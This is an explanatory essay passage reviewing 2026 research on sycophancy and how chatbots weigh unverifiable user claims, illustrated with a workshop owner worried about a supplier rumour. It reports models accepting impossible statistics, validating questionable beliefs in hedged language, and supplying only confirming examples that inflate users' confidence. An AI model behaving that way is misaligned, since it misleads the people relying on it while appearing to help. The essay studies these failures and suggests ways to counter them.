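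The models almost always found the error when they saw that claim alone and had instructions to review its statistics, but in the group chat they mostly let it pass. Adding the impossible statistics to a description of the source's method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 once noted that the margin was suspiciously tight but still put its estimate close to that source's. Precise figures can therefore make a rumour more influential. If the owner's friend puts the chance of collapse at 73.4%, the advisor should ask how anyone could have calculated that figure.

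Pradhan and Goley found that warnings produced blanket scepticism, because every model that came to trust impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. This slightly understates the best results. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 became more discerning when given a checklist of the exact errors to look for, though few users could write such a list. The paper measured influence on a scale from 0, where a model's estimate matches the average of the other sources, to 1, where it matches the disputed source's. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28, and that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. For GPT-5.4, the figures fell from 0.48 to 0.26 and from 0.58 to 0.54.

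### What only the user could know

Many of these tests, including the main one by Shapira and colleagues, use questions that a model could answer without its user. This gives researchers an answer key, but it also means that the user's assertion adds very little. If a model can already name the capital of France, a user who thinks it is London gives it no useful information. The workshop owner, however, can pass on what a haulier told her this morning, which the model has no other way to get. A model trained only to do well on questions with known answers might learn to dismiss whatever it can't confirm, including the most useful information she can offer.

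A few studies come closer to her case. For *TrustMI* (2026), Lasnier, Froger and colleagues built 2,000 conversations around claims that an assistant can't check, such as a user saying they have a certain qualification or have already completed a step. Each conversation has two possible replies that help with the request, but only one relies on the claim. If the owner asked for a letter to a new supplier because, she said, the old one was failing, a letter that relied on her claim might commit her to switching at once. The other letter might ask for prices and delivery times, which would be useful whether or not she was right.

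Lasnier and colleagues used these pairs to find patterns of internal activity that could make six models rely on users more or less. Developers can therefore adjust how much a model relies on its users. The study doesn't establish how much reliance is right, and a single setting for every claim would have the same weakness as an instruction to resist all users.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues label unverifiable personal experiences separately from unsupported factual claims. The owner's message may contain both. Hearing the story was her own experience, and the advisor will usually have no reason to doubt that her friend told it to her. But only the story supports the claim that the supplier is failing, so the advisor can leave its estimate of the risk at whatever the evidence supports. If she adds that she would rather pay more than risk a stoppage, she is stating a preference. Bhattacharjee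 and colleagues hold that a model should respect genuine preferences, and they do not count doing so as sycophancy.

The test closest to the owner's rumour is a game in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026). A model must judge which of two urns a chip came from. It sees one chip, and a simulated reporter draws another in private and announces its colour. The announcement is truthful 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and must decide how reliable it considers the reporter. The model can't check the reporter's chip, but researchers can calculate exactly how strong the announcement is as evidence.

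For example, suppose that 70% of the chips in one urn are red and 30% in the other, and that a chip is equally likely to come from either urn. If the model sees a red chip directly, the probability that it came from the first urn is 70%. If the model has only a report of a red chip from someone who is truthful 80% of the time, the probability is 62%. It falls to 57% if that person only heard the colour from someone else who is equally truthful. Researchers could build on this by letting the model ask whether the reporter drew the chip or heard about it, and then checking whether its estimate changed by the right amount.

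None of these studies tests whether chatbots ask useful questions about where a report came from and use the answers well. The models that Basta and colleagues studied asked the user to clarify in 16.9% of conversations, but the simulated user followed a script and never answered, so a model that withheld judgement until it heard back would have gained nothing by asking. In the owner's case, the answer could matter more than anything else in the conversation, because it might reveal that the friend works for the supplier's bank, or for its rival.

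### How a rumour comes back as confirmation

An advisor can also mislead the owner without changing its own estimate, if it gives her material that fits what she already suspects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. The person tells a chatbot her hypothesis, and it responds with examples that fit. She takes them for a fair sample of the world, so each one makes her more confident. But the chatbot would have found examples for a false hypothesis just as readily, so across many such people, the share who are right doesn't rise.

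They tested this with 557 people who tried to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6 and told a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, what they thought the rule was. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and then saw 8-10-12 would feel more sure of the guess, although the sequence fits both rules. A sequence such as 14-4-8 would have shown that the guess was too narrow.

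| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than one instructed to confirm every guess, and it raised people's confidence by a similar amount. Random sequences worked best, perhaps because a sequence such as 2-8-14, chosen to contradict one narrow guess, can suggest another. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating. This may have improved the group's result a little but is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

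Suppose the rumour has raised the owner's estimate of her supplier's risk to 30%, and she asks an agreeable chatbot what signs of trouble it can find. It mentions a late payment, a departed manager and falling orders. If she treats each sign as twice as likely for a failing supplier as for a sound one, her estimate rises to 77%. But a chatbot that looks only for bad signs will find some for almost any firm. If it would find each sign for 95% of failing suppliers and 90% of sound ones, the three together should raise her estimate only to 34%.

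Those signs may all be genuine, so checking the chatbot's facts wouldn't reveal the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a similar pattern in which an AI validates a questionable belief in hedged language. In one example, a user suggests that global warming will soon cause human extinction, and the AI replies that many people are also concerned about climate change. The reply is true, but a user could easily take it as agreement.

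The rumour may then spread with the chatbot's apparent support. If the owner tells her friends or another chatbot that an AI has also found signs of trouble, they may count this as a second source. Shapira and colleagues found that most models moved nearly as far towards a lookup tool's answer when a user reported it as when the tool gave it to them directly. A report that "the other AI checked and agrees" could have a similar effect, although the researchers didn't test this.

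A chatbot's memory of its user can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a user profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation containing personal details also raised the rate, even when the details were about someone else. Long analytical text about other matters lowered it slightly. An advisor that has discussed the owner's worries for weeks may therefore be more likely to agree with her next one.

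The order in which a model receives information also matters. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a test of two models on questions they could answer correctly on their own. After reading a passage that contradicted their knowledge, one still gave the right answer only 8% of the time and the other 12%, though both were free to use what they already knew. The paper proposes having the model note, before it answers, whether its own knowledge confirms, contradicts or adds to particular facts in the passage. The model then reports separately the passage's claims, its own knowledge and how the two relate. The user states in advance how far to trust each source.

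The workshop owner can also start a new conversation and ask how likely the supplier is to fail before she mentions the rumour. When she does mention it, she should ask what the chatbot would expect to find if the supplier were sound and what it would expect if the supplier were failing. If the estimate then rises from 5% to 30%, she will know that the whole increase came from her friend's story and that the chatbot has not confirmed it.
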